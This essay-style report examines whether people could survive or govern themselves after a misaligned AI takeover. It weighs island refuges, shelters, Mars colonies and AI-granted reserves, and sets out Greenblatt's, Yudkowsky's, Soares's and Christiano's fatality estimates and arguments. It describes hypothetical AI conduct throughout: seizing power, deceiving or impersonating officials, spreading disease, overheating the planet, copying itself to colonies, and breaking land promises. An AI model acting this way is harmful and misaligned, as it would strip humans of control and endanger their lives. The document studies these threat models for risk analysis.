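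Leicht instead recommends that countries offer American companies land and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their best models, and become very good at making things that AI companies need. This is sensible advice while people control those models, but it would be disastrous for a region trying to stay free of an AI that had already taken over elsewhere, because hosting its data centres would give the AI a foothold there. Such a region would probably have to accept the slow decline that Leicht warns about.

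### From being poor to being conquered

A region can be much poorer than its neighbours and still govern itself. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot safely force a new government on a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence can restrain even states with far better technology. To deter a stronger state, a weaker one only needs to be able to do more damage than the stronger state will accept.

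Even a region with nuclear weapons might find an AI harder to deter than a government, because an AI has no population to lose. It would have data centres and factories to protect, but it could build spares in many places, and missiles would threaten it less once most of its industry was off Earth.

Faster growth could also make the missiles less useful. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that AI could sharply reduce the cost of designing and producing missile defences. If an interceptor costs $100,000 and a missile costs $1 million, the defender can fire five interceptors at every missile and still spend half as much as the attacker. The defences would have to work, which missile defences often have not, but cheaper defences could arrive without any advance in robotics.

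*Against racing to AGI* presents an alternative view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, an AI that was only cleverer than its rivals might not be able to defeat them. That is reassuring for the first years of a takeover, before the AI has many factories, but much less so after its industry has doubled ten times.

The AI would still need a reason to attack, such as the region's minerals. While its economy was small, buying copper from the region might be cheaper than fighting for it. As its economy grew, the same war would use a smaller share of its output, so even a minor benefit could make conquest worthwhile.

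The region could also become uninhabitable without being invaded. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If an AI-run economy started at that level and its energy use doubled ten times, it would give off heat equal to roughly an eighth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the energy came from nuclear fusion or from collectors in space, this heat would add to what the planet already receives and could warm it by many degrees. The human-run region would warm too, and it would have no way to make the AI stop.

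People in the region would probably see the danger coming. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines "trampling" as using an overwhelming AI advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty. It warns that governments afraid of this might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. A human-run region would have a similar reason to act early, since its weapons, exports and allies would count for less every year. It might attack the AI's factories while it still could, or try to negotiate a settlement while the AI still needed something from it. Waiting would be safer only if the region had good reason to expect the gap to stop growing.

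## Islands, bunkers and Mars as places to go

People who could not defend their own country against an AI might try to move somewhere safer. For more than a decade, researchers have compared places where people could survive a global catastrophe, and large islands in the Southern Hemisphere usually do best. But they mostly considered pandemics and nuclear winters, and an AI, unlike these, could search for survivors.

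### How researchers rank islands

A refuge is a place where enough people would survive a catastrophe to rebuild afterwards. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, emphasise isolation and self-sufficiency. They think the best refuge would be completely independent of the Earth's surface, perhaps underground or in space, though the people inside would have to grow food and deal with their waste. Islands are cheaper because people already live and farm there. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) finds that islands could protect people from many lesser dangers, especially disease, but that tsunamis and infected birds could still reach them.

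Two New Zealand researchers, Boyd and Wilson, have produced the most detailed rankings of islands as refuges. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020) compared 20 island states. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) combined 14 measures into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Islands also did relatively well in the early phases of Covid-19, which supports the ranking.

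Boyd and Wilson then considered disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear war that fills the upper atmosphere with soot. They took each island's food production per person, reduced it by the loss that a climate and crop model predicted, and rejected any island left with less than 2,200 calories per person per day. In the most severe war they considered, harvests in China, France and the United States fell by more than 97%, and only five of 38 islands passed: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. They also compared islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, social cohesion, education and military spending, and ranked Australia first and New Zealand second. The crop model is controversial, and its predictions are probably near the worst case.

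Food alone would not keep New Zealand running as a modern country. Nearly all its food travels by road, but it imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery. It also imports most spare parts and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. If trade stopped for good, Boyd and Wilson think the country might sink to roughly the farming economy of the eighteenth century. The food surplus is also less secure than it looks, because it is mostly milk. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates that New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war.

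*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on pandemics, blocked sunlight and the collapse of infrastructure, and found no place that could withstand all three. Australia came closest, but it would still need trade. Some desirable qualities also conflict, since remote islands seldom have much industry.

### What changes when the danger looks for people

Neither Boyd and Wilson nor Jehn and colleagues rank places for surviving an AI takeover. Several qualities that help in their scenarios would help much less against an AI trying to find people, and some would be harmful.

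| Quality of the island | In a pandemic or nuclear winter | If an AI is looking for people |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by ocean | Keeps out infected travellers and softens the cold | Slows ships, but not radio signals |
| Most people use the internet | Helps the government inform people | Gives the AI a way in |
| Surplus energy and large industry | Keeps farms and hospitals working | Gives the AI a reason to take the island early |
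| A trusted central government | Gets people to follow emergency rules | Gives the AI a few officials to deceive or impersonate |
| Strong armed forces | Keep order and turn back raiders | Help only if the AI is not much stronger |

Australia produces about three times as much energy as it uses. This surplus helps it withstand a nuclear winter, but might also make it one of the first places an expanding AI would want. New Zealand's banks keep some of their data on computers overseas, so an AI that controlled those computers could interfere with the country's payments from abroad.

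The island with the best defences is the best refuge from a disease, which does not choose its targets, but an AI might attack that island first because it holds the most survivors and industry. Vanuatu manufactures very little, which makes it a poor place to rebuild civilisation and might make it a better hiding place. But it could not fight off an AI that later decided to attack. Few places would be good at both resisting an AI and escaping its notice.

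A refuge from an AI takeover would also have to last much longer than one from a pandemic or nuclear war, because the takeover might never end. Pandemics end, and the soot from a nuclear war would clear within a decade or so. Supplies for those years would be useful because normal trade might return afterwards. New Zealand introduced a rule in 2025 requiring fuel importers to hold 21 days' supply of diesel. Even a hundred times that amount would last less than six years.

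### Whether an AI would miss some people

Even without prepared refuges, people live in so many remote places that killing everyone would be difficult. This argument featured prominently in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 89 experts wrote forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

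The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Hadshar, who summarised the results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for the year 2100:

| | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Dividing the second column by the first suggests that the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts roughly 25%. Both groups seem to have thought that most such catastrophes would leave survivors, although a ratio of two medians may not match what any one forecaster believed.

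In the written arguments, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 people live in groups with no contact with the outside world. Another thought that even an AI trying to turn everything into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village. A third thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither would threaten it.

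Some forecasters replied that an AI could kill these people without meaning to. It might use up something they needed to live, or cool the planet because computers work better in the cold. Others thought rival AIs might destroy humanity while fighting each other.

The forecasts are now old, since the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at only 0.03%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts it above 10% within the next decade, which is more than 300 times as high for a much shorter period. Hubinger is one person who works on the problem full time, so his figure should not simply replace the median of a large group. The arguments about deserts and islands, though, do not depend on when powerful AI arrives.

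RAND, the research organisation that ran the Los Angeles crisis exercises, tested the same argument in a 2025 study. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe them out, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

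Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the planet, but thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about. For disease, the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

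Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, human helpers who would keep its secret for long enough, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. The fourth would matter most to people in hiding. An AI that still needed human engineers to run its power stations might fail when society collapsed, and the survivors would then no longer need to hide from it.

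A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. If it killed at the same rate everywhere, about 530 of them would be in New Zealand, enough to keep the species going but hardly enough to run a country. A community that had isolated itself in time would be much better off because its doctors, farmers and officials would still be alive.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude from scattered populations that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm begins, why it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why no group survives or recovers. Evidence for one of these steps does not prove the next. Their demand is fair, and many stories about AI catastrophe do not meet it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that surviving for a stated period differs from surviving indefinitely, and the case that scattered groups would survive indefinitely is weaker.

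### Survivors in the path of industry

*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the AI risk Q&A website AISafety.info, replies to the tournament's forecasters. It accepts that an AI might not bother to hunt people in remote places, but argues that an AI with uncontested control of the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Long before then, it might cover the land with factories, overheat the planet with waste heat or collect the sunlight that plants need. An explosion has a limited radius and people can become immune to a disease, but neither kind of limit would stop an expanding industry.

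The danger could seem remote until very late. Built-up areas cover about 1% of the world's habitable land. If an AI's industry started with the same area and doubled it every year, it would fill all the land in just under seven years. One year before the end, half the land would still be free of it, and people in a fishing village on a distant coast might not yet have seen any of its machines.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, some of which AISafety.info states itself. The AI has to be a superintelligence that gains complete control and cares only about something alien to people. People might survive if somebody stopped it partway, or if it cared about them a little. Some of the forecasters also expected an AI to look for resources in space, though it would probably have to build a lot on Earth first.

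An AI that did want to kill everyone could also do so slowly. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects to Vermeer's study on the grounds that once humans have lost control for good, the AI has billions of years to finish whatever it plans. A hidden community with a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. It could last indefinitely only if the yearly risk kept falling, perhaps because the survivors hid better or the AI lost interest in Earth.

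Survivors whom an AI ignored would also have little freedom. As AISafety.info notes, they would be harmless to it only until they started rebuilding civilisation. If they built a power station, a radio network or an army, they might attract its attention. The argument from scattered populations therefore applies to small groups that stay weak, and much less to a country of five million people with ports, courts and a parliament.

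The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much, and they remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They were closer on whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, which could mean extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So many people who think extinction unlikely still see a substantial risk of a future in which the survivors would be few or miserable.

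### The shelters that people are building

Some people who work on AI are already preparing. Rob Price interviewed several of them for Business Insider, and *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) reprints his article in Chinese. One of them, a researcher at a small AI safety laboratory whom Price calls Henry, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He planned to protect his family with a tent made for growing plants indoors, using a fan to push air in through several high-grade filters so that germs could not leak in. He expected this to cost less than $10,000, including food for three years. He later bought land in California for a more permanent shelter.

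Price also spoke to Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm whose company, Fonix, sells a ready-made shelter for $39,000 and has taken advance orders.

There is a reasonable case for these shelters. Vermeer's team thought that isolated communities would be the main obstacle to killing everyone with disease, and a filtered room lets people isolate themselves quickly. If each of Horn's shelters held four people, protecting 1% of humanity would cost about $800 billion, roughly 30% of what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. But Henry's family would run out of food after three years, and if the AI still held power outside, they would have to come out and live under it.

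Richer people have more elaborate arrangements, although the original reports often describe fears other than an AI attack. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) repeats a remark Ilya Sutskever made as OpenAI's chief scientist: "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The remark comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, whose source was a researcher in the room. In Hao's account, Sutskever expected governments everywhere to want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection from other people. He added that going into the bunker would be optional.

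Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and some land in California that he could fly to. In a pandemic, he planned to go to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel. When a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked about a bunker in 2023, Altman said that none of this would help if AGI went wrong. Wired reported in 2023 on a large underground space at Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calls it a "little shelter".

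Wealthy Americans have been interested in New Zealand as a refuge for years. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told the New Yorker in 2017 that buying a house there had become code for preparing for disaster. He guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of hideaway. One of their worries was that AI would take people's jobs and the public would turn on the technology industry, so here too they feared people rather than machines.

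Thiel's experience shows that money can help a foreigner get citizenship and land in New Zealand. The New Zealand Herald revealed in January 2017 that he had become a citizen in 2011, and documents later showed that he had spent only 12 days in the country beforehand. He also bought a large estate near Lake Wānaka, but in 2022 local planning officials refused to let him build a lodge there because of its effect on the landscape. The refusal should probably reassure anyone who wants to live in a place that humans still govern, but it also means that a foreign billionaire cannot count on being allowed to build a bunker.

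### Moving 1% of humanity

A few thousand rich people could move to New Zealand tomorrow. For everyone else, transport is the first difficulty. New Zealand had about 3.9 million visitors in 2019, the last normal year before the pandemic. One per cent of humanity is about 83 million people, so at that rate:

83 million ÷ 3.9 million per year ≈ 21 years

Moving just 1% of humanity to New Zealand would take 12 years instead of 21 if the newcomers also took the seats of New Zealanders returning from trips abroad, because the country could then receive about 7 million people a year. If Australia opened its airports too, and took in newcomers at the rate it received visitors in 2019 (9.5 million a year), the original 21 years would fall to about six.

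Tourists also go home, which makes these figures far too generous. In 2022, its record year, New Zealand approved about 50,000 new homes. With three people in each, that many homes a year would house 150,000 newcomers, so housing 83 million people would take more than 500 years. People fleeing for their lives would accept tents and crowded rooms, but they would still need clean water and hospitals.

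By Boyd and Wilson's figures, Australia could feed about 85 million extra people even in a severe nuclear winter, and New Zealand about 4 million. Together that is slightly more than 1% of humanity, though a single year of arrivals at the 2019 rate would use up nearly all of New Zealand's share. In normal sunlight, the two countries could feed about 140 million extra people by the same calculation. But they already export much of this food, so people elsewhere would go without if newcomers ate it. The farms would also need imported diesel and fertiliser, which might no longer arrive.

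Politics would probably set the lowest limit on how many people are admitted. After the war in Syria began, Lebanon had more refugees per resident than almost any other country, about one for every four. At that ratio, Australia and New Zealand would admit about 8 million people, or 0.1% of humanity.

A refuge that protects the people already in it might admit nobody else. Islands do well in pandemics largely because they can close their borders, though Boyd and Wilson say that how quickly each country could do this needs more study. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March 2020 and made returning citizens spend two weeks in a guarded hotel. When the government released about 3,000 rooms in September 2021, tens of thousands of people queued for them online, many of them New Zealanders who could not get home.

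A country hiding from an AI would have even more reason to close its borders. Any traveller might carry an infected phone or an engineered disease, or be working for an AI that had paid, threatened or persuaded them. If officials could not tell who was dangerous, keeping everyone out might be the safest policy, however cruel.

People would also need to know when to leave. In a sudden takeover, they would have almost no time. Planes brought about 10,700 visitors a day to New Zealand in 2019, so a week's warning would save about 75,000 people at most. Even this assumes that airline booking systems, air traffic control computers and the fuel supply kept working while an AI was taking over the countries that ran them.

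In *AI 2027*, people get no useful warning because life keeps improving until the attack. A gradual loss of control would give people years to leave, but each year they could reasonably decide to wait. Someone with a job, a house and elderly parents in Ohio would not leave just because another government department had started using AI. By the time the danger was obvious to everyone, the refuge would probably have closed its border.

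The people most likely to be admitted to another country are those who move early, while the danger is still uncertain, and who have money or skills that the country wants. Since 2025, for example, New Zealand has offered residence to foreigners who invest NZ$5 million there. But people who move early have to guess which country will stay under human control. If they guess wrong, their new country may fall to AI before the one they left.

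### Mars

If no place on Earth is safe, people might leave it. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has long described a city on Mars as a backup for humanity. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article, Maureen Dowd described a conversation Musk had at SpaceX some years earlier with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, superintelligent AI. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, because people would need somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis, amused, replied that the AI would follow them there.

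Vitalik Buterin similarly argued in a 2023 essay on technology that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, unlike a war or a pandemic, and that "even Mars may not be safe."

Distance would protect a Mars colony from disease and bombs, but much less from software. A spacecraft takes six to nine months to reach Mars, and a good opportunity to launch one comes about every 26 months. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes. An AI on Earth could therefore send messages, software and even a copy of itself to the colony's computers before the next supply ship launched. The colonists could refuse to connect those computers to anything that received signals from Earth, but then they would have to manage without Earth's help.

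In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, two commenters disagreed about whether space colonies would let people escape it. The first argued that a small group founding a colony would at least start out in control of it, and that for most of the past 10,000 years, people who disliked their society could sometimes leave and start another. The second replied that a hostile AI takeover would not be local, and that a colony able to survive without Earth was decades away at best.

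The first commenter said the second was thinking of a sudden takeover. If people lost control slowly, AI would speed up the building of colonies for some years while humans still controlled the money and the rockets. Their ability to leave would rise until they lost control of both, then fall to zero. Colonists who left before then might get away. The second commenter answered that a colony built by AI and dependent on it would run the same risks as Earth.

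That answer seems right for the kind of colony people are likely to build. On Mars, every person needs air, water, food and protection from radiation, while a robot needs mainly electricity and spare parts, so the economic pressure to replace people with machines would be even stronger than on Earth. The colonists would also have to trust the software that controlled their air, since they would have no other air to breathe if it failed.

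A Mars colony would have to be large to manage without Earth. Musk has suggested it would need about a million people. If 1,000 ships left at every launch opportunity with 100 people in each, moving that many would take ten departures over about 20 years. Moving 1% of humanity to New Zealand would take roughly as long, for about 80 times as many people. The colony would still have to make its own medicines, machine tools and computer chips, which no country does entirely by itself.

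The first commenter wanted colonies to be as small as possible. A few hundred people who had left Earth to preserve human self-government could agree on rules far more easily than a country of ten million. They would also encounter less AI-made culture, and nobody would have a large business to protect. But a colony of 300 might have only one surgeon and nobody who could repair its nuclear reactor, so it would probably rely on AI to fill the gaps.

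The colonists could reduce the danger by using simple programs they had checked before leaving and by refusing updates from Earth, so that their systems would be less likely to fail at the same time as everyone else's. If people on Earth slowly lost their influence but no AI was hostile, the colony might keep governing itself for generations. It would have much less chance against an AI expanding into space, because Mars is one of the nearest large supplies of metal and rock beyond Earth and the Moon.

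## Land that AI leaves to humans by choice

People on a remote island might survive an AI takeover because the AI did not yet need their land, or because it had decided to leave them alone, much as India does with North Sentinel Island. In the second case, they would not need to hide or fight, but their safety would depend entirely on what the AI wanted.

People who worry about AI mostly agree that an AI that had taken over could spare some humans while giving up very little, but they have argued for years about whether it would.

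### Three ways a takeover could kill people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that people with obedient AIs would gradually lose power, considers what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power.

The takeover itself might kill people. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might spread a disease to improve its odds of winning, or kill people afterwards because they could still threaten it. Other AIs might kill many people in failed attempts. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer.

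Expanding industry might kill the survivors later, for example by boiling the oceans, even if the AI had nothing against them. Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AI has no motive at all for keeping people alive.

Finally, the AI might want to kill people, or to change them against their will in ways they would consider as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, but AIs learn a great deal about humans in training, so one might end up with strange preferences about them.

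### What it would cost to spare everyone

For an AI seeking the resources of the whole universe, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. It would have to slow its expansion while it moved them somewhere safe, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would reduce the resources the AIs eventually control by well under a billionth.

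An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them a billionth of the reachable universe. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so a billionth would be four galaxies.

Greenblatt sees two possible reasons for an AI to spare humans. It might care a little about them for their own sake, or someone else might reward it for keeping them alive, such as aliens it met later who valued humans. He also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each expects the other to reason the same way. These ideas are very speculative, but keeping humans alive would take so few of the AI's resources that only a few of its possible trading partners would need to care about humans.

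### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68, or about 70%

He then allows for a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more than slightly, which lowers the 20% to 15%. He also allows for AIs that have no interest in rapid growth. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. His other estimates are:

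| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding industry | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to the 25% that he gives. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people who die is then:

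0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The average covers some takeovers that kill everyone and others that kill almost nobody, so it does not mean that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

All of these figures are personal judgements. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and his estimates have changed a lot. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. When somebody asked why it was so high, he lowered it to about a third, and later to perhaps 20%. He doesn't think people should act very differently if the true figures are much higher or lower, because humans would lose control of the future either way.

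### Why a low price may not be enough

Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about an AI that does not care about people at all. Such an AI would burn forests for energy because they contain more energy than it takes to collect it. It would also collect the sun's light, and the Earth would freeze. It would do this even if it had plenty of energy elsewhere, since it could take both. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The remaining horses are alive mostly because some people like having them around.

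In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would need a reason to leave humans sunlight, even if doing so took very little of its energy. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, it would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap large enough to light the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily gives Arnault no reason to pay.

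People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that a country's labor is worth more than its land. If the AI could make more from $77 of sunlight than people could, it would do better to keep the sunlight.

Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs will be content with less. He argues that if an AI company built a superintelligence that took one solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

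He is right that the size of the solar system protects nobody by itself. But he makes clear that his argument applies to an AI that does not care about people, and Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would kill everyone. Billionaires do pay for things they care about, even when other people find those things pointless. One of Nesov's commenters mentioned Jeff Bezos, who paid to raise Apollo 11's rocket engines from the seabed. The commenter added that nobody else got to choose the project, so people might not like what a slightly generous AI gave them.

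### Whether an AI would care slightly

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that even a very weak preference would outweigh the tiny cost. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form as messily as people's do. He could understand somebody putting the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans as low as 50%, but not 10%.

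He has also pointed out that humans, the only minds of this kind observed so far, care a little about weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. One example is weak evidence, but it makes it hard to be confident that AIs will have no such concern.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that wants free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them. Even an AI fond of humanity might want to change people in some ways, just as people who love nature might alter mosquitoes so that they stopped killing children.

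Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is, because someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else. Soares did not accept this argument, but the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and reshape them. Greenblatt's estimates already include the worst of these outcomes, because he counts drastically changing a person without their consent as death.

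In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes liked his reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at only 10 to 15%. Most of that came from possible trade with aliens, and just 1% from preferences that the AI picked up in training. The commenter argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about real people, there would have been no takeover. With 12% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, the calculation becomes:

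0.12 × 0.85 ≈ 0.10

The AI would then have a strong enough motive to spare people only about 10% of the time, instead of about 70%. Most of the disagreement about extinction therefore comes from one number that nobody knows how to measure.

The commenter's 1% seems too low, because an AI might absorb some concern for people from human writing and still want other things enough to take over. But Greenblatt's 85% depends heavily on trade, and in the discussion he put the chance that the AI itself would be slightly kind at roughly 50%. A reader who gives no weight to aliens or acausal trade might use that figure instead, which would make the chance of a sufficient motive about 43%. Industry would then be more likely than not to kill most people.

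Another reader objected that a slight preference need not lead to any spending. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans in it, but want four more galaxies even more. Greenblatt agreed that some AIs would think like this, but he expects others to be more like people, most of whom would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

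### Why an AI that cared might still not spare people

An impatient AI would lose much more from the delay. If it valued each year 1% less than the year before, waiting a month would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about one part in 1,200, more than 800,000 times the billionth that a patient AI would lose. But such an AI would have less reason to take over the world and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

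Competition between AIs could have the same effect. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double in size every month, and one stops for a month to protect people. Its rival would then have two thirds of the total. If both stopped, neither would lose its share, but each would have to trust the other. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to pull ahead too quickly for a long race.

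A race would also make it harder for a human-run country to survive as a buffer between two rival AIs, because either AI could fall behind if it left the country's land unused.

The AI might also see the people it spares as a threat. Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing people may be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent police to every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. This is a good answer if the AI is already far ahead, but Soares's worry is more serious soon after a takeover, when the AI has fewer machines and people still have laboratories and weapons.

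Even an AI that wanted to save people might not get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their other work. He thinks a superintelligence would probably do better.

### A region, a shelter or a computer

The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources would leave them no land. Greenblatt suggests that scanning people's brains and running them as digital copies might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might therefore put everyone in shelters and boil the oceans.

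Nesov describes options that would take even fewer resources. The AI could digitise everyone now and rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. It could also let everyone die, keep some genetic data and the contents of the internet, and later raise new humans among AIs that pretended to be human.

It would be odd for an AI with a large industry to leave humans a reserve in just one region. To keep New Zealand habitable, it would have to keep the whole planet's air and temperature within limits that people could stand. It would then already be making most of the sacrifices needed to preserve the Earth, and clearing people out of Australia would gain it little beyond extra land.

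A regional reserve makes more sense in the early years, when the AI's industry is too small to overheat the planet and needs only some of the land. The AI might also have promised territory to people who helped it win. Keeping that promise could show other AIs, or aliens it met later, that it was trustworthy. But it might also break the promise, as the Spanish broke their treaties with Cortés's allies.

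If the AI cared about what people wanted, it might let them stay where they were, since most people would rather not move to a shelter. But it would then have as much reason to spare people in Ohio as in New Zealand. Moving somewhere like New Zealand might still help someone survive the takeover itself, particularly if the AI used disease or war. Moving would help much less against industry that changed the whole planet, and if the AI put everyone in shelters, the AI would choose where they went.

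### Whether a reserve is under human control

Suppose the AI does leave people some land, and they run their own schools, courts and farms there. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three ways in which they might lack power:

- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good daily lives.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.
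- Domination is being subject to somebody else's illegitimate power.

People on a comfortable reserve would be almost completely disenfranchised, though not incapacitated, because the AI would make every important decision outside the border and could overrule them inside it.

Whether an AI dominates people living on land it chose to leave them depends on whether unused power counts as domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it does, so in his view a person with a kind master who never interferes is still not free. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's standard to superintelligence and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. Rost doubts that better institutions alone could fix this if the AI were permanently far more capable than people.

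Rost is more hopeful about limiting which decisions the AI makes. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the most local authority that can handle a problem should deal with it, and self-government has value even where a distant authority would do the job better. By this standard, a reserve's own courts and schools would be worth having. But somebody has to enforce the boundary between the two authorities, and no court would have power over both the AI and the reserve.

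An AI that leaves land to humans might take it back if the land became valuable, as the United States did with the Sioux. It promised them the Black Hills by treaty in 1868, prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux compensation, which they have refused because they want the land. People living on land reserved by an AI might have no court that could award them even compensation.

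The freedom of people in these areas would depend partly on how strong the AI was. Bales thinks an AI has most reason to control people when it is powerful enough to do so but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. A much stronger AI might leave them alone. It might even let them build large computers, because it could easily defeat any AI they trained. But if it guarded against surprises by assigning several police to each person, they would have very little privacy in which to govern themselves.

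Nesov expects something like this to be the normal outcome if AI companies stay on their present course. On this view, most people would survive and might live extremely well, but would never control more than a tiny share of the universe's resources. Nesov compares the AIs to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would not let it die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers mistreat animals.

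One commenter replied that this outcome requires a delicate balance, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share some power with them. Another noted that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and other species. Nesov's argument relies on AIs having the same slight concern for people as Greenblatt's does, so it gives little independent reason to expect that people would survive. It is a good argument that people who survived for this reason would probably remain disempowered.

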